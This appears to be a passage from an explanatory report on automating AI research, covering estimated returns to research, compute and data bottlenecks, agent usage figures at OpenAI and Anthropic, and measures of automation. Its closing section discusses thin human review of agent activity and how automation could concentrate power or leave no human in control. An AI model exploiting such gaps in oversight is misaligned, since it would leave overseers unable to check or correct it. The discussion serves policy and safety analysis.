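The estimate of r may be too high, because computing power grew rapidly in the years the data cover, and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on it. The average λ of 1.40 may be a sign of this. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should normally keep the increase below double. The estimate could also be too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and a more capable AI researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones.

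Ho and Whitfill's second method used data on OpenAI instead of papers, and this is one place where counting people correctly could change the answer. It divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs, weighted by their share of spending. The continuous annual growth rates were 1.1 for efficiency, 1.3 for computing power and 0.85 for staff, with a weight of 0.67 on computing power:

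r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

That is just below the level needed for acceleration. But the growth rate of 0.85 is for OpenAI's entire staff, and its research staff have probably grown more slowly. With 0.43, the rough rate estimated earlier for Anthropic's researchers, r becomes 1.09. So whether r is above 1 can depend on whether non-research staff are counted. However, the difference is well within the error of the other inputs, and the higher figure assumes that the number of researchers grew at a similar rate at both companies.

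If experimental compute stays fixed, the cube-root assumption reduces all these values to a third of their size, so even the highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6. The new AI workforce would still speed up research at first, but the acceleration would not sustain itself.

Ho and Whitfill also doubt that the underlying model applies to such large workforces. Economists designed it for economies in which research grows by a few per cent a year. Taken literally, it predicts that a lab with unlimited copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, would make unlimited progress in five minutes. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and a training run can take months.

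### Ideas, data and tasks that AI does not supply

The comparison with lab staff also leaves out ideas that labs get from elsewhere. For example, the transformer uses residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network and came largely from computer vision. If academics and researchers in other fields supply many of the labs' best ideas, multiplying the labs' own workforce may not multiply progress by as much.

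Systems past the general AI research threshold could also do the academics' work. Adding outside research effort to the human count lowers the ratio, but based on the table above, it would still be in the hundreds on Chan and colleagues' central estimate.

Outside ideas also affect the estimates of r. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the labs, so including it would make total research input grow more slowly for the same progress. Ho and Whitfill therefore think the true returns may be higher than they measured. They acknowledge that the correction could be small, because it is often unclear whether an academic idea will work at the scale of a frontier model.

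Data are a more serious constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most progress in algorithms has really been progress in data. If so, part of the credit belongs to the people who write and grade training examples, and automated researchers would have to find another source of that data or keep buying it. In programming and mathematics, models can already generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that pass a test. In biology, the test may be a laboratory experiment that takes weeks.

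AI may also improve only some parts of training. Suppose two necessary processes each use half the computing power. If AI makes one of them need almost none, the total falls by nearly half, and further savings have to come from the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with tasks where answers are easy to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with choosing a new architecture.

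Tasks that only people can do also limit acceleration. If people still do a tenth of the work at the same speed, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats reducing the share of tasks reserved for humans as a separate requirement for acceleration. In its model, better technology both shrinks that share and increases the AI labour that each chip supplies. A lab needs both because the tasks depend on one another. Systems past the general AI research threshold would remove the limit imposed by human-only tasks.

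### Software alone or chips as well

Researchers who expect software alone to cause an intelligence explosion generally compare AI labour with the labs' own staff, because they hold computing power constant. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, for example, keeps the number of chips fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to software quality. This comparison excludes chip designers and factory technicians. Their past work was essential, but the chips already exist, so the software can improve without AI replacing these workers.

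Shulman gave a practical reason for concentrating on software. A better chip design helps only chips made afterwards, whereas a lab can use better software immediately on every GPU it owns.

Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more computing power. If computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the overall pace. A tenfold increase in software progress would then make AI as a whole improve only five times as fast, so a year's progress would take about ten weeks instead of five.

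If hardware has to improve too, the human count should include chip researchers. The labs' direct contributors and the roughly 54,000 people who work on AI hardware total 61,000 to 70,000, and 20 million researcher-equivalents would still be about 300 times as many. A shortage of design labour is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle. Shulman thought the equivalent of a million chip designers would quickly find most of the improvements possible with TSMC's existing manufacturing processes.

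Further hardware improvements would require new processes, machines and factories. An AI workforce would need robots or human technicians, electricians and builders to do physical work such as pouring concrete and connecting power supplies. Even a small batch of prototype chips takes months to manufacture. Hardware progress would probably accelerate much later than software progress, and much less at first.

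Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, which make better AI. This loop could make rapid AI progress last longer, because more chips relieve the shortage of experimental compute. Cunningham and colleagues include the loop in their model but expect it to work more slowly than improvements in software. Theoretical work cited by Chan and colleagues suggests that automating both hardware and software research fast enough could cause an intelligence explosion, even if some tasks remained hard to automate.

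### What AI agents do at the labs now

AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, already work more hours than people do at some labs. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The figure was 3.1 in mid-August and less than 1 before June, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

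OpenAI adds up the time that all its agents run, including those started by other agents, and divides by eight hours to get agent workdays. The figure of 5.7 agent workdays per human workday equals about 46 hours of agent time, or roughly two agents running day and night for each person. The measure counts running time regardless of results, so eight hours spent on a failed repair count as much as eight hours spent finding a better way to train a model.

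Anthropic instead reports how many agents are working at any one time, which was about 30,000 in research and engineering in August 2026. If they all ran around the clock, they would supply 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day, or about 45 for each of the company's roughly 2,000 direct contributors. But Anthropic says that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. If this applies to all 30,000, the active time falls to about nine workdays per contributor each day, much closer to OpenAI's figure.

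Token counts can exaggerate labour even more than running time does. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. At GPT-5's 2025 price of $10 per million output tokens, $600 would buy 60 million tokens, or 120 researcher-days by Chan and colleagues' conversion. This estimate is rough because agents spend much of their budget reading files and newer models have different prices, but even a tenth of it would be 12 researcher-days. OpenAI describes a meaningful acceleration of its research but does not claim a 12-fold one. Token use has also risen far faster than any plausible measure of output. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025.

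People still do much of the work that determines what the agents achieve. OpenAI reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People also set priorities and choose which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output. OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had many more chips, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from the agents.

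At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to the company's software by November, but it led only 26% of research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues also cite an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also found that the company's internal AI systems had probably contributed. A doubling is a big change for a research field, but it is far smaller than the growth in agent hours.

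Other ways of measuring the effect are weak too. As METR (2026) explains, few benchmarks of AI research include a good human comparison, and many of their problems are much simpler than improving a highly optimised frontier model. An experiment comparing researchers with and without AI would be ideal, but is very difficult to run. Surveys are easier, but people may overestimate how much AI helps them.

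Cunningham and colleagues used survey results to estimate how close labs are to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more people or chips. They measured models' ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimated that a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. If returns to research are 1, acceleration sustains itself when each extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

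For the current figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models that were 16 points apart. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI over roughly that range, or about 9% per point. This is below the 15% needed, and they think the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, but they also think the benefit per point has been rising. The 15% threshold also depends on their assumption that lab staff tripled every year. If research staff grew at the slower rate of 0.43 and accounted for a third of spending, the threshold would be about 12%.

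Labs could replace some of these guesses with records they already have. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including the number and seniority of human researchers, how labs divide their computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to computing. A fall in researcher numbers would suggest that AI was replacing people, but headcount alone would have missed the change so far, because labs have kept hiring while agents took over more of the work. The measures are more informative together. If a lab used far more computing power to run research agents while its human workforce shrank, automation would be the most likely explanation.

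### Control in fewer hands

A lab that relies on fewer researchers needs fewer people to agree to its decisions. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that if automation leaves very few human researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop and release dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them from inside or outside the company.

Employees now have some influence because a lab cannot function without them. After most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, he was reinstated within days. The same threat would be much less effective in a lab with millions of AI researchers. With a smaller human staff, there would also be fewer people who might notice a dangerous project, refuse to work on it or tell a regulator.

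The OpenAI example also shows that employees don't always restrain the person in charge, since they overruled the board on the chief executive's behalf. A few people already make the most important decisions. According to Pistillo and colleagues, chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees decide whether to start a large training run or release a model. Automation would change how many other people have to cooperate to carry out those decisions.

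Human review is already a small part of the process. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people examine about 50 of them. If agents also took over decisions about research priorities and releases, the remaining managers might have formal authority over work they could no longer follow. The danger would then be that no human was in control, which is a different problem from too few people being in control.

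The effects could extend beyond the labs. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between companies, governments and branches of government work only while none of them can vastly outthink the others. An intelligence explosion could give one company or state that advantage. If governments automated their own work, an attempt to seize power would also need the cooperation of fewer officials.

Automation could strengthen oversight in other ways. AI agents leave detailed logs, and employers can monitor them continuously, which most people would not accept for themselves. Researchers who no longer write routine code could spend that time checking what the agents do. If rival labs or open-source developers caught up quickly, no one company would keep a large lead.

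The wider human workforce would also remain a check for some time. If a lab automated all of its research, a few people could control that research, but they would still depend on TSMC's technicians, power companies and the people who build and run the lab's data centres.
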